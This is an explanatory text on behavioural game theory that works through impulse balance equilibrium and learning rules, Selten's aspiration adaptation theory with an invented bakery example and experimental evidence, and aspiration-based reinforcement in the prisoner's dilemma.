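Player 1 does better with Up against Left and with Down against Right. Player 2 does better with Right against Up and with Left against Down. Whatever they choose, one of them could have done better by choosing differently.

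Only one of these payoffs is as low as zero, so we need to define a loss before we can count losses extra. Selten and Chmura count any payoff below a player's security level as a loss, because the player could have avoided it whatever the other player did. The security level is the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a single pure strategy. Player 1 might get nothing from Up but always gets at least 7 from Down, so the security level is 7. Player 2 gets at least 6 from Left and at least 4 from Right, so the security level is 6.

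The security level serves as an aspiration level. In Simon's theory, a satisficer keeps a choice whose payoff meets the aspiration level, but in impulse balance theory, a player with such a payoff still feels an impulse toward a better one. The aspiration level affects only how strong that impulse is.

Selten and Chmura then halve the part of every payoff that lies above the security level. Player 1's payoff of 10, for example, becomes 7 + 3/2 = 8.5. The transformed game is:

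| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 7.5, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Down** | 7, 6.5 | 8.5, 4 |

Halving gains has the same effect as counting losses twice. If player 1 chooses Up and player 2 chooses Right, player 1 gets 0 instead of 10. Counting losses twice adds the loss of 7 relative to the security level to the foregone payoff of 10, giving an impulse of 17. In the transformed game, where gains are halved, the impulse is 8.5, which is half of 17. All the other impulses are also half as large, so the balance between them is the same.

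### Solving game 3

The transformed game has four impulses. Player 1 receives an impulse of 0.5 toward Up after choosing Down against Left, and an impulse of 8.5 toward Down after choosing Up against Right. Player 2 receives an impulse of 4 toward Right after choosing Left against Up, and an impulse of 2.5 toward Left after choosing Right against Down.

Let pU and pD be the probabilities of Up and Down, and let qL and qR be those of Left and Right. In an impulse balance equilibrium, each player's expected impulses in the two directions are equal:

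- Player 1: pU × qR × 8.5 = pD × qL × 0.5
- Player 2: pU × qL × 4 = pD × qR × 2.5

To solve these equations for any game of this kind, let c be player 1's impulse toward Up divided by the impulse toward Down, and let d be player 2's impulse toward Right divided by the impulse toward Left. The equations become

pU/pD = c × qL/qR and (pU/pD) × (qL/qR) = 1/d.

Substituting the first into the second gives (pU/pD)² = c/d and (qL/qR)² = 1/(cd). Since each player's probabilities add up to 1,

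pU = √c / (√c + √d) and qL = 1 / (1 + √(cd)).

In game 3, c = 0.5/8.5 ≈ 0.059 and d = 4/2.5 = 1.6. Impulse balance therefore predicts that player 1 will choose Up 16.1 per cent of the time and player 2 will choose Left 76.5 per cent of the time.

Selten and Chmura had twelve groups of eight students play this game for 200 periods, with randomly changing opponents.

| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 0.273 | 0.909 |
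| **Impulse balance equilibrium** | 0.161 | 0.765 |
| **Observed** | 0.198 | 0.793 |

Impulse balance misses the observed frequencies by 3.7 and 2.8 percentage points, while Nash equilibrium misses them by 7.5 and 11.6. The treatment of losses again accounts for much of the success. With the original payoffs, impulse balance would predict almost the same frequency of Up, 0.162, but only 0.659 for Left. Selten and Chmura found that halving gains improved the fit of impulse balance across all twelve of their games. They had settled on this version after two pilot games, which they left out of the comparison. (A later section compares impulse balance with other equilibrium concepts over the full set of games.)

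The two equilibria also respond differently to a player's own payoffs. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other player is indifferent, so player 1's probabilities depend only on player 2's payoffs. If we raised player 1's payoff for Up against Left from 8 to 12, the Nash probability of Up would still be 0.273. The impulse balance probability would rise from 0.161 to 0.300, because player 1 would forgo much more by choosing Down against Left. Selten and Chmura note that in experiments, people tend to choose a strategy more often when its payoff rises.

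### Two ways of adding up impulses

An equilibrium describes where play might settle, but not how players get there. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2008), in *Learning in experimental 2 x 2 games*, proposed two learning rules based on impulses. In both, a player keeps a running total of the impulses toward each strategy. If Rᵢ(t) is the total for strategy i at the start of period t, the player chooses strategy i with probability

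pᵢ(t) = Rᵢ(t) / (R₁(t) + R₂(t)),

and then adds the latest impulse:

Rᵢ(t + 1) = Rᵢ(t) + rᵢ(t).

Both totals start at zero, and the player chooses each strategy with probability one half until both are positive. The procedure resembles Roth and Erev's reinforcement learning, except that the totals grow with forgone payoffs instead of received ones. A player must therefore know their own payoff table and see what the other player did. Because the rules use the other player's actions but not that player's payoffs, they are uncoupled but not completely uncoupled.

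The two rules differ in when an impulse occurs. Let πᵢ and πⱼ be the transformed payoffs that a player's two strategies, i and j, would have earned against the other player's last choice.

- **Impulse balance learning:** rᵢ(t) = max(0, πᵢ − πⱼ) if the player chose j, and 0 if the player chose i.
- **Impulse matching learning:** rᵢ(t) = max(0, πᵢ − πⱼ), whichever strategy the player chose.

Players learn only from their mistakes under impulse balance learning, but under impulse matching learning a player who made the right choice also receives an impulse toward it.

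The second rule, impulse matching, takes its name from probability matching, a pattern psychologists observed in early learning experiments. Suppose a player wins 1 for correctly guessing which of two strategies an opponent will choose, and the opponent chooses the first one 70 per cent of the time. Under impulse matching, the player will eventually guess the first strategy about 70 per cent of the time and so be right in 58 per cent of periods, compared with 70 per cent for a player who always guesses the first strategy.

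Chmura and colleagues simulated both rules 500 times for each of the twelve games, copying the group sizes and the 200 periods of the experiment. They state that the two rules have the same resting point in these games, but their simulation results for game 3 are far apart:

| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| **Impulse balance learning** | 0.227 | 0.594 |
| **Impulse matching learning** | 0.157 | 0.770 |
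| **Impulse balance equilibrium** | 0.161 | 0.765 |

Impulse balance learning does not lead to impulse balance equilibrium. In that equilibrium, a player's expected impulses in the two directions are equal, so the two running totals would grow at the same rate. The player would then move away from the equilibrium, toward choosing each strategy half the time. Solving for the learning rule's resting point in game 3 gives probabilities of 0.227 for Up and 0.594 for Left, exactly as in the simulations.

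Impulse matching avoids this problem. The total for Up grows by 0.5 whenever the opponent chooses Left, and the total for Down grows by 8.5 whenever the opponent chooses Right, whatever player 1 does. The ratio of the totals therefore approaches (0.5 × qL)/(8.5 × qR), which is the value of pU/pD that satisfies player 1's balance equation.

### One step at a time

A third rule, impulse response, ignores the size of the foregone payoff. Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025) used it to simulate a three-player game in *Taming selten's horse with impulse response*. In their version, a player's probability of choosing a strategy rises by 0.01 if that strategy was the best response to what the others did last period, and falls by 0.01 if the other strategy was. It stays the same if both were equally good or if the change would take it below 0 or above 1. The adjustment depends only on the last period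 and involves no randomness.

Suppose player 1 in game 3 currently chooses Up with probability 0.20 and, under the two cumulative rules, has totals of 2 for Up and 8 for Down. The player then chooses Down. The next probability of Up depends on the rule and on what player 2 did:

| | Player 2 chose Left | Player 2 chose Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Impulse balance learning** | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| **Impulse matching learning** | 0.24 | 0.11 |
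| **Impulse response** | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Against Left, Down was a small mistake, and all three rules make Up more likely. Against Right, Down was correct. Impulse balance learning changes nothing, impulse matching learning makes Down much more likely, and impulse response makes it slightly more likely. The cumulative rules adjust more slowly as the totals grow, while impulse response always takes steps of the same size.

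Impulse response also has different resting points. In the experiment that Neugebauer and colleagues simulated, players chose probabilities directly and could roughly infer the other players' probabilities. A player following the rule stops adjusting only when no change in probability would raise their expected payoff, so if all the players have stopped, they are at a Nash equilibrium. In game 3, by contrast, expected impulses balance at a point well away from the Nash equilibrium.

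The small steps also distinguish impulse response from Cournot adjustment, in which players jump straight to the ex-post best choice. Goerg, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2016), in *Impulse Response Dynamics in Weakest Link Games*, show that this difference can determine which of many equilibria a group reaches. In their basic game, four players each have 50 units and decide how much to contribute to a group account. Each keeps the rest and also receives twice the lowest contribution in the group. The best response is to match the lowest contribution among the other three, so any amount is an equilibrium if everyone contributes it.

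Suppose the players start at 5, 15, 25 and 35. Under Cournot adjustment, the lowest contributor jumps to 15 while the other three drop to 5, and in the next round everyone contributes 5. Under impulse response with steps of one unit, the lowest contributor rises while the others fall. The two lowest meet at 10 and stay there, and the other two keep falling until they also reach 10.

Goerg and colleagues compared this game with two variants. In the first, the lowest contributors receive nothing from the group account unless everyone contributes the same. This gives them a reason to raise their contributions until they match the highest contributor, and the predicted outcome in the example is 20. In the second, the other players also share what the excluded players would have received. Even when all contributions are equal, a player can then earn more by contributing slightly more than the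 others, so contributions rise to 50.

In an earlier experiment with 96 students, average contributions had followed the same order, at 11 in the basic game, 22 with exclusion and 38 with redistribution. Each group played ten rounds and then started again for another ten. Goerg and colleagues simulated both halves, using only the groups' actual first-round contributions in each. By the last round, the simulated averages were 13, 24 and 41, against actual averages of 8, 17 and 41. The simulations fitted the first ten rounds less well. Having simulated players take two steps instead of one after a payoff below the security level of 50 brought the simulations slightly closer to the data, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

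Part of this success comes from differences in initial contributions. Students in the basic game contributed significantly less than the others from the first round, before they could have learned anything from hindsight. But the rule predicts the same order even when all the groups start from the same contributions.

### More than two strategies

The bidding task has a hundred possible bids but only one balance equation, because bids can be ordered from low to high. Strategies in most games have no such order. For these games, Selten and Chmura suggest the general principle that the expected impulses toward each strategy should equal the expected impulses away from it, unless there are none away from it. With two strategies, this gives one equation per player, as in game 3. With three or more, the principle does not specify which strategies should receive an impulse.

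Imagine a person who chooses between A, B and C before a coin lands:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 |

B guarantees a payoff of 1, which is the security level. Halving the gains above that level turns each 2 into 1.5. After choosing C and seeing heads, the person would have done better with either A or B.

One possibility is that the person receives an impulse only toward A, the best choice in hindsight. B is never the best choice in hindsight, so nobody receives an impulse toward it, and anyone who chooses it always receives an impulse away from it. The impulses can balance only if nobody chooses B and people split evenly between A and C.

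The person might instead receive impulses toward both A and B, of 1.5 and 1 respectively. Choosing the wrong one of A and C then creates an impulse of 1 toward B, and choosing B creates an impulse of only 0.5 toward the better of A and C. The impulses balance when people choose B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each.

Both versions reduce to the same equations when there are only two strategies, so we cannot use the results from game 3 to determine which is right. Selten and Chmura sketched one generalisation in an appendix. In 2014, Chmura, Goerg and Selten published a test of a generalised version on games with three strategies per player.

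## Aspiration adaptation theory: adjusting several goals without maximising

Impulse balance theory measures every mistake in payoffs, so it needs a single payoff for each outcome. Many decisions have no such payoff. The head of a firm may care about profit, market share and quality, but not know how much market share would make up for a lower profit. Heinz Sauermann and Selten published a theory of such decisions in German in 1962. *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten, 1996) restated it more formally in English, and a journal version followed in 1998.

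Aspiration adaptation theory extends Simon's satisficing to several goals. The decision maker sets a target for each goal, finds out whether all the targets are achievable together, and then raises or lowers them one at a time. The decision maker does not combine the goals into a utility function or maximise anything.

Selten's lecture *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (2011) defended this departure from standard theory. Maximising expected utility requires consistent preferences and probability judgements, and checking a large set of judgements for consistency is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always works. Selten concluded that people cannot be the decision makers standard theory describes. This conclusion is too strong, because a problem that is hard in general can be easy in the small cases people usually face. But aspiration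 adaptation theory doesn't depend on this argument. It requires only that decision makers can't or won't say how much of one goal they would give up for another.

### Targets, urgency and retreat

A goal variable is a quantity the decision maker wants more of. Low costs can be a goal too if we count costs as negative numbers. Each goal variable has a scale of separate values, such as profits of 20, 25 and 30. The partial aspiration level for a goal is the value the decision maker currently aims for. The aspiration level is the list of these targets for all goals, and all possible lists form the aspiration grid.

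The urgency order ranks the goals by how much the decision maker wants to raise their targets. The retreat variable is the goal whose target he or she lowers when the current targets are not achievable together. It need not be the least urgent goal, since a firm may see no hurry to improve quality but still refuse to lower it. Both can change as the targets change. For example, a firm that has secured a good profit may find market share more urgent.

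The decision maker pursues these goals through actions. Rosenfeld and Kraus (2011), in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, give examples such as raising the price by 5 per cent, or lowering it by 10 per cent while spending 15 per cent more on marketing. The decision maker may know only the direction in which each action moves each goal. For an imaginary bakery, this qualitative picture might be:

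| Action | Profit | Market share | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advertise more** | − | + | 0 |
| **Buy better ingredients** | − | + | + |
| **Raise prices** | + | − | 0 |

Three rules then govern the targets. Woodside, Lai and colleagues (2009), in *Interpreting Bounded Rationality in Business and Industrial Marketing Contexts*, call them the upward, downward and end rules:

- If the current targets are feasible and at least one could be higher, raise the most urgent of those by one step.
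- If the current targets are not feasible, lower the retreat variable by one step.
- If the current targets are feasible and none could be higher, stop and carry out the plan.

The decision maker does not know in advance which lists are feasible but can check any particular one. Selten had in mind a top manager who asks each department whether it can deliver.

### A bakery with three goals

Suppose the bakery's most urgent goal is monthly profit (in thousands of euros), followed by market share and then its customer rating out of 5. Its retreat variable is market share. All the numbers here are invented.

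| Profit | Market share | Rating | Feasible? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 4.0 | Yes | Raise profit |
| 25 | 10% | 4.0 | Yes | Raise profit again |
| 30 | 10% | 4.0 | No | Return to 25 and raise market share |
| 25 | 12% | 4.0 | Yes | Try all three goals again |

From the targets in the last row, the owner cannot raise profit to 30, share to 14 per cent or the rating to 4.5 without lowering another target. The owner therefore stops adjusting the targets and carries out the plan.

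The next month, flour becomes more expensive and the same targets are no longer feasible. The owner lowers the market share target to 10 per cent, which is still infeasible, and then to 8 per cent, which is feasible. Now the upward rule applies again. A profit of 30 is not feasible, and the owner already knows that a share of 10 per cent isn't either. But with less advertising to pay for, the bakery can afford better ingredients, so a rating of 4.5 is now feasible. The owner can't raise any target further, so the bakery settles on a profit of 25, a share of 8 per cent and a rating of 4.5.

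The owner stopped at the first combination that could not be improved, without asking whether it was the best feasible one. Someone with a utility function would compare all such combinations. A different starting point or urgency order might have led the owner to a different combination.

Risk can be treated as another goal. A bank, for example, might set a target for the highest default rate it could survive. It then has to decide which crises to prepare for, but it does not have to estimate how probable they are.

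### Choosing goals in a simulated monopoly

For decades there was little evidence on whether people behave this way. People's goals and targets are usually private, so an experimenter has to give participants a reason to write them down. Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2012), in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, did this with a computer-simulated monopoly. Each of 63 participants ran a firm for 50 periods and earned money in proportion to its total profit. They knew which variables affected which others and where delays occurred, but had no numbers for these effects.

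Participants could choose goal variables from a list that included current profit, quality, brand awareness and costs, and could combine several into a new one. They set a target for each, and the computer showed whether the targets were feasible and whether any could be raised. They could change goals and targets at any time. Selten reports that 92 per cent of the goal systems in use at the end of a period contained more than one variable, although participants could have aimed only for the highest profit each period.

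That would have been a poor plan, because neglecting quality and advertising raises profit now but lowers it later. Participants whose goals more often covered profit, quality and brand awareness earned more over the 50 periods. The most successful participant had such goals in every period and earned over 94 per cent of the maximum, which the researchers could calculate because they knew the exact equations.

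In an earlier report, *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (2008), Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch found a strong positive correlation between profit and a participant's tendency to stick to the same set of goals. Participants with at least median success changed their goal variables less often than the rest. People who are losing money have good reason to try other goals, so this doesn't show that sticking to the same goals causes success.

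Many participants eventually reached targets that they barely changed for several periods, and these participants tended to be more successful than the others. Some of them then broke the theory's rules to look for more profitable targets. Under the theory, a decision maker who has reached targets that cannot go higher should carry them out, even if a much better combination exists elsewhere on the grid.

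### Could any behaviour fit the theory?

One objection is that we can invent aspirations to fit whatever a person did. Whether the bakery gives up market share or quality, we can say afterwards that the goal it gave up was its retreat variable.

Recording the targets before people act removes some of this freedom. Selten, in *Experimente über dynamische Investitionsentscheidungen in einer stochastischen Umgebung*, derived three predictions about recorded targets and tested them with 68 economics students. Each ran a financial institution for up to 60 periods, with rare crises that could bankrupt it. The prediction depends on what the computer has just said about the current targets:

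| Current targets | Prediction | Observed | Share of possible moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feasible, could be higher** | Raise exactly one | 80% | 13% | 67 points |
| **Not feasible** | Lower exactly one | 77% | 13% | 64 points |
| **Feasible, cannot be higher** | Go on to the next period | 86% | 6% | 80 points |

The fourth column corrects for luck. Suppose someone has three goals and each target can rise, fall or stay the same. Only three of the 27 possible moves raise exactly one target and leave the others the same, so a person who picked a move at random would satisfy the prediction 11 per cent of the time.

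The theory predicts behaviour much better than assuming random moves does, but people may have other reasons for changing one target at a time. Doing so is easier to follow, and the software encouraged it with an option to display the highest feasible value of any one target that could be raised. However, the software had no such option for lowering targets, and people followed the theory's prediction about lowering them almost as often.

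The objection still applies to the urgency order and the retreat variable, because the three predictions specify how many targets will change and in which direction, but not which ones. A person who lowered a different target every time for no reason would satisfy the second prediction. For a stricter test, researchers could ask people for their urgency order and retreat variable in advance, or estimate both from early periods and use them to predict behaviour in later periods.

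The objection applies more strongly to evidence without recorded targets. Rosenfeld and Kraus asked nearly 70 people how they would solve two optimisation problems and nearly 100 others to program agents to solve them. They also studied over 100 negotiations between people. They looked for signs such as handling variables one at a time and lowering earlier targets, and found key elements of the theory in the overwhelming majority of people and agents. This is useful because all these problems had numerical scores, so people used such methods even when they could have combined their goals. But key elements are easier to match than a full set of rules. Rosenfeld and Kraus also quote Selten's description of the theory as "a useful point of departure" that would probably need changing after extensive experiments.

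The designer of a programmed agent can specify its urgency order and retreat variable directly. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, built the rules into a small AI model that approves or rejects actions on computer systems. They added a minimum level for each goal, and the model refuses every option if all of them fall below a minimum. It made the right decision in 83 per cent of 352 security tests, compared with 78 per cent for a similar model that received the same priorities as text. On another set of 200 tests, it scored 82 per cent and the similar model scored 86.

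### Looking ahead and looking back

Selten developed both aspiration adaptation theory and learning direction theory, but they describe different mental activities. In learning direction theory, a person who has already acted sees what would have paid more and adjusts a single choice, such as a bid. In aspiration adaptation theory, a person who is still planning considers what is feasible and adjusts a list of targets. This planning doesn't involve forgone payoffs, and people can change their targets many times before they act.

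In the investment experiment, another 68 students faced the same task but entered investments and loans directly, without setting goals. Until the first crisis, they tended to increase their risk, significantly more so than the students who set goals. Learning direction theory would predict this, since in every quiet period a riskier portfolio would have earned more. Selten's explanation is that people learn nothing about crises from quiet periods, and that they notice this when they have to set a target for the default rate they could survive.

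Whether setting goals led to better results is less clear. Among students who avoided bankruptcy, those who set goals earned more on average (348 units against 258). But this excludes the 51 per cent of goal setters and 44 per cent of the others who went bankrupt. Across all students the averages were 189 and 168, and Selten notes that standard tests could not be applied to that difference. Among goal setters, students who followed the theory more closely tended to earn more, but the correlation was only 0.24.

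### Two sellers in one market

In the monopoly and investment experiments, each participant faced only a computer, but in a game, what is feasible depends on what other people do. Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009) studied this in *Satisficing in sales competition* with 128 students in Jena, who played in pairs as sellers and changed partners every period.

Each seller chose a quantity, and the price was the demand level (12, 24 or 48) minus the total quantity. There were no costs. Before knowing which demand level would occur, sellers stated for each one how much they would sell, how much they expected the rival to sell and how much profit they aspired to. They were paid either for accurate expectations or for the highest stated aspiration that their actual profit reached.

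Suppose demand is 24 and a seller expects the rival to sell 8. Selling 6 would bring a profit of (24 − 6 − 8) × 6 = 60. If the seller aspires to 62, the plan is inconsistent. The seller could keep the aspiration and search for a better quantity, such as 8, which would bring 64. This is satisficing search. The seller could instead keep the quantity and lower the aspiration to 60, which is aspiration adaptation.

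During the first 12 periods, the software made sellers revise any plan whose aspirations exceeded the expected profits. In the 1,044 cases that needed revision, sellers changed the aspiration 66 per cent of the time, their own quantity about 17 per cent of the time, and their expectation about 17 per cent of the time. *Satisficing search versus aspiration adaptation in sales competition* (2011), the journal version, interprets this as support for aspiration adaptation over satisficing search.

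The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. A seller who expects the rival to sell 8 cannot earn more than 64, so no quantity will meet an aspiration of 70. Lowering an aspiration also takes no calculation, as Berninghaus and colleagues point out. When revision became optional in the last 12 periods, sellers revised only 150 of the 1,368 cases that the software flagged.

The upward rule did worse. In 93.6 per cent of the plans that met the requirement, at least one aspiration was below the profit the seller expected. Under aspiration adaptation theory, the seller should have raised it, which was possible without changing anything else. Sellers may have kept their aspirations low because they were unsure of their rival and wanted to name a safe figure, or because the software did not tell them that an aspiration could be higher. Very few sellers were maximising either, since only about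 3 per cent chose the best quantities for their expectations and also aspired to the full profit.

### From one decision maker to several

The experiment supplied each seller's forecast of the rival's sales, which the theory lacks. Without a forecast, a seller cannot tell whether a profit of 64 is feasible. If the rival sells 12 instead of 8, the most the seller can earn is 36. To predict play over time, we would also need a rule for how forecasts change and an account of what happens when several people adjust their targets at once.

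When sellers raise their profit targets simultaneously, they can all end up earning less. Suppose two sellers have no costs and the price is 24 minus their total output. If both sell 6, each earns 72. A seller who expects the rival to stay at 6 can expect to earn 81 by selling 9. But if both raise their targets and sell 9, the price falls to 6 and each earns 54. Both must then lower their targets, and the theory does not determine whether they will return to profits of 72, settle at the Nash equilibrium profit of 64 or keep adjusting.

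Research on bargaining adds a rule about how the two sides' concessions relate. Berninghaus and colleagues cite experiments by Reinhard Tietz in which each negotiator had a series of aspiration levels and both sides moved down a level equally often. *Refining Raiffa* (2019) builds a model of price negotiation on similar principles. Howard Raiffa's original model recommends a price that is fair in monetary terms, while the revised one predicts a range of prices at which the two sides do equally well relative to their own aspirations.

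## Reinforcement relative to an aspiration level

In aspiration-based reinforcement, a player takes an action, compares the payoff with an aspiration level, and becomes more likely to repeat the action if the payoff was above that level and less likely if it was below. The player doesn't need to know what the others did or earned, so the rule is completely uncoupled. The player also doesn't need to forecast what the others will do, whereas a seller who follows aspiration adaptation theory needs a forecast of the rival's behavior to judge whether a profit is feasible.

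In the prisoner's dilemma, players who repeat an action when its payoff satisfies them and switch when it doesn't can go on cooperating, even though mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. If both players aspire to a payoff of at least 2, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both, and satisfied players don't look for a higher payoff.

### The Bush–Mosteller rule with an aspiration level

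In 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache applied a version of Bush and Mosteller's learning rule to the prisoner's dilemma. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated and extended their work. After each round, the player turns the payoff π into a stimulus

s = (π − A) / M,

where A is the aspiration level and M is the largest distance between A and any payoff the player could receive. The stimulus therefore lies between −1 and 1. If the player chose the last action with probability p, the new probability of choosing it is

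- p + ℓs(1 − p) if s is positive,
- p + ℓsp if s is negative.

The learning rate ℓ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the player moves.

Suppose both players have an aspiration level of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, and cooperate with probability 0.5. The possible payoffs are 0, 1, 3 and 4, so M is 2.

| Outcome for the player | Payoff | Stimulus | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
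| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | −0.5 | 0.625 |
| **Only this player cooperates** | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| **Only this player defects** | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

After mutual cooperation, the probability of cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. Mutual defection lowers the probability of defecting from 0.5 to 0.375, so the probability of cooperating also rises to 0.625. Under Roth and Erev's cumulative reinforcement, the payoff of 1 from mutual defection would have made defection more likely.

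If ℓ is 1 and every stimulus is either 1 or −1, the player always repeats a satisfactory action and always switches from an unsatisfactory one. This rule is called win-stay, lose-shift. Two cooperating players who use it with an aspiration level of 2 recover quickly from a mistake. If one defects by accident, the defector earns 4 and keeps defecting, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Compared with continued cooperation, the accidental defector gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the next, even though neither player intends to punish the other.

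### Outcomes that reinforce themselves

Macy and Flache called an outcome like mutual cooperation a self-reinforcing equilibrium. In the definition that Izquierdo and colleagues use, both players choose one action with certainty and both earn more than their aspiration level. It need not be a Nash equilibrium. Which outcomes qualify in the prisoner's dilemma depends on what the players want:

| Both players' aspiration level | Self-reinforcing outcomes |
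|---|---|
| **Between 0 and 1** | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection |
| **Between 1 and 3** | Mutual cooperation |
| **Between 3 and 4** | None |

With fixed aspirations between 1 and 3, the players' probabilities of cooperating approach 1 in the long run, wherever they start. This is puzzling at first, because on average the rule pushes players away from full cooperation. If both have an aspiration level of 2 and cooperate with probability p, the average change in p is

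ℓ(1 − p)(0.5 − p − p²).

The average change in p is positive when p is below about 0.37 and negative above it. Players therefore tend to drift toward cooperating about 37 per cent of the time, a point that Macy and Flache called a self-correcting equilibrium. Even when p is 0.99, the average change is downward, because a rare defection lowers p for both players much more than another round of cooperation raises it.

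They escape through an unbroken run of mutual cooperation. With a learning rate of 0.5, each such round removes a quarter of each player's remaining probability of defecting. Two players who start at 0.9 therefore cooperate forever with probability

(1 − 0.1)² × (1 − 0.075)² × (1 − 0.05625)² × …,

which is about 44 per cent. If the run breaks, they fall back and eventually get another chance, so sooner or later a run never ends.

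Slow learners can take a very long time to settle into cooperation. With a learning rate of 1/16, the same calculation gives 0.14 per cent instead of 44. In simulations that started from p = 0.5, Izquierdo and colleagues found that players with a learning rate of 0.5 were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With a learning rate of 1/16, the probability of cooperating was still close to 37 per cent after more than two million rounds. Laboratory games rarely last more than a few hundred rounds, so 37 per cent is the more useful prediction for slow learners.

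Mistakes make the aspiration level matter even more. If players occasionally take the wrong action, no run of cooperation lasts forever, but with an aspiration level of 2 and fast learning they soon return to it. With an aspiration level of 0.5, mutual defection is satisfactory too. Players who started at 0.9 and made no mistakes ended up cooperating about 70 per cent of the time and defecting about 30 per cent of the time. When they made rare mistakes, mutual defection appeared to be the only lasting outcome in the simulations. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 4, which makes both less cooperative. This happens whether the mistake interrupts mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so a single act of cooperation among defectors strengthens defection.

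### Consistent aspirations and protected equilibria

The assumption that aspiration levels lie between 1 and 3 needs a justification. In *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994) required aspirations to be consistent, meaning that each player's aspiration level equals the long-run average payoff it leads to. This requirement alone excludes very little, because two defectors who aspire to 1 will get 1. They therefore asked which outcomes survive small random disturbances, or trembles, in players' probabilities.

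Mutual cooperation persists for much the same reason as under win-stay, lose-shift. A defection satisfies the defector but not the other player, who becomes more likely to defect too. Once both defect, both have reason to return to cooperating. Bendor and colleagues stress that this works only if the same two people keep meeting. In a large population with changing partners, a defector gains 1 and someone else suffers the victim's reaction.

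Mutual defection also survives. In *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (1998), Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray attribute this to its being a protected and strict Nash equilibrium. Protected means that a player who deviates cannot hurt the other player, and strict means that the deviator earns less. If one player deviates from mutual defection, their payoff falls from 1 to 0 and they soon return to defecting. The other player's payoff rises from 1 to 4, so they have no reason to change.

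Cournot competition has no such protection. In the earlier example of two sellers whose price is 24 minus their total output, each sells 8 and earns 64 in the Nash equilibrium. If one tries selling 9, the other's profit falls to 56, which is no longer satisfactory, so the other starts trying different quantities. The only pure outcome that survives in this kind of market is maximal collusion, which in this example has each seller selling 6 and earning 72.

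*Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, published by the same three economists in 2001, lets aspirations change between rounds. Each round consists of many plays of the game, after which players adjust their aspirations toward the average payoff they received in that round. If this process settles on a pair of pure strategies, both players earn at least their security levels, and the outcome is either Pareto-efficient or a protected Nash equilibrium. The process can settle on any strict protected equilibrium and on any efficient outcome that gives both players more than their security levels. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can therefore settle only on mutual cooperation or mutual defection. If only one player defects, the outcome is efficient, but the cooperator gets 0, which is less than the 1 that any player can guarantee by defecting.

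Where players end up therefore depends on what they wanted at the start.

### Aspirations that move during play

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) reached a stronger conclusion in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* by letting aspirations change during play. A player repeats an action if its payoff met the aspiration level. If the payoff fell short, the player may switch, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Aspirations follow the payoffs a player receives, with occasional random shifts, or trembles. If aspirations move slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

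When both players are defecting with aspirations of 1, a tremble that slightly raises player 1's aspiration leads player 1 to try cooperating. Player 1 earns 0 and soon defects again, but player 2 has meanwhile earned 4, which raises player 2's aspiration above 1 as well. Now neither player is satisfied with the payoff of 1 from mutual defection. If both try cooperating in the same round, they earn 3 each and keep cooperating.

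Moving from mutual cooperation to lasting mutual defection is much harder. Suppose two players who aspire to 3 are cooperating and a tremble leads one of them to defect. The other soon defects too, and both are dissatisfied with a payoff of 1. Their aspirations fall slowly, so they have many rounds to return to cooperation before they learn to accept 1.

In Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray's work, a windfall of 4 doesn't raise anyone's aspiration until the round is over, so a contented defector stays content. Whether mutual defection lasts therefore depends on how soon aspirations rise after a lucky payoff.

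Aspirations can also move too fast, which can destroy cooperation. Suppose two players use win-stay, lose-shift, both start with an aspiration of 3, and player 1 defects by mistake. After every round, each player's aspiration moves a fraction ε of the way to the payoff that player just received. The table lists player 1's action first, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | Choices if ε = 0.1 | Aspirations | Choices if ε = 1 | Aspirations |
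|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | D, C | 3, 3 | D, C | 3, 3 |
| **2** | D, D | 3.1, 2.7 | D, D | 4, 0 |
| **3** | C, C | 2.89, 2.53 | C, D | 1, 1 |
| **4** | C, C | 2.90, 2.58 | D, D | 0, 4 |
| **5** | C, C | 2.91, 2.62 | D, C | 1, 1 |

With slow adjustment, cooperation returns in round 3. If aspirations instead jump straight to the last payoff, a player who has just earned 0 is satisfied with 1. The players are therefore never both dissatisfied with mutual defection at the same time, and they repeat rounds 2 to 5 forever.

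Napel (2002) studied satisficing players in an ultimatum game with two choices each. Play became efficient in the limit without favouring a particular division of the money. In simulations, a player did better by being slow to change aspirations and slow to switch actions after a major disappointment.

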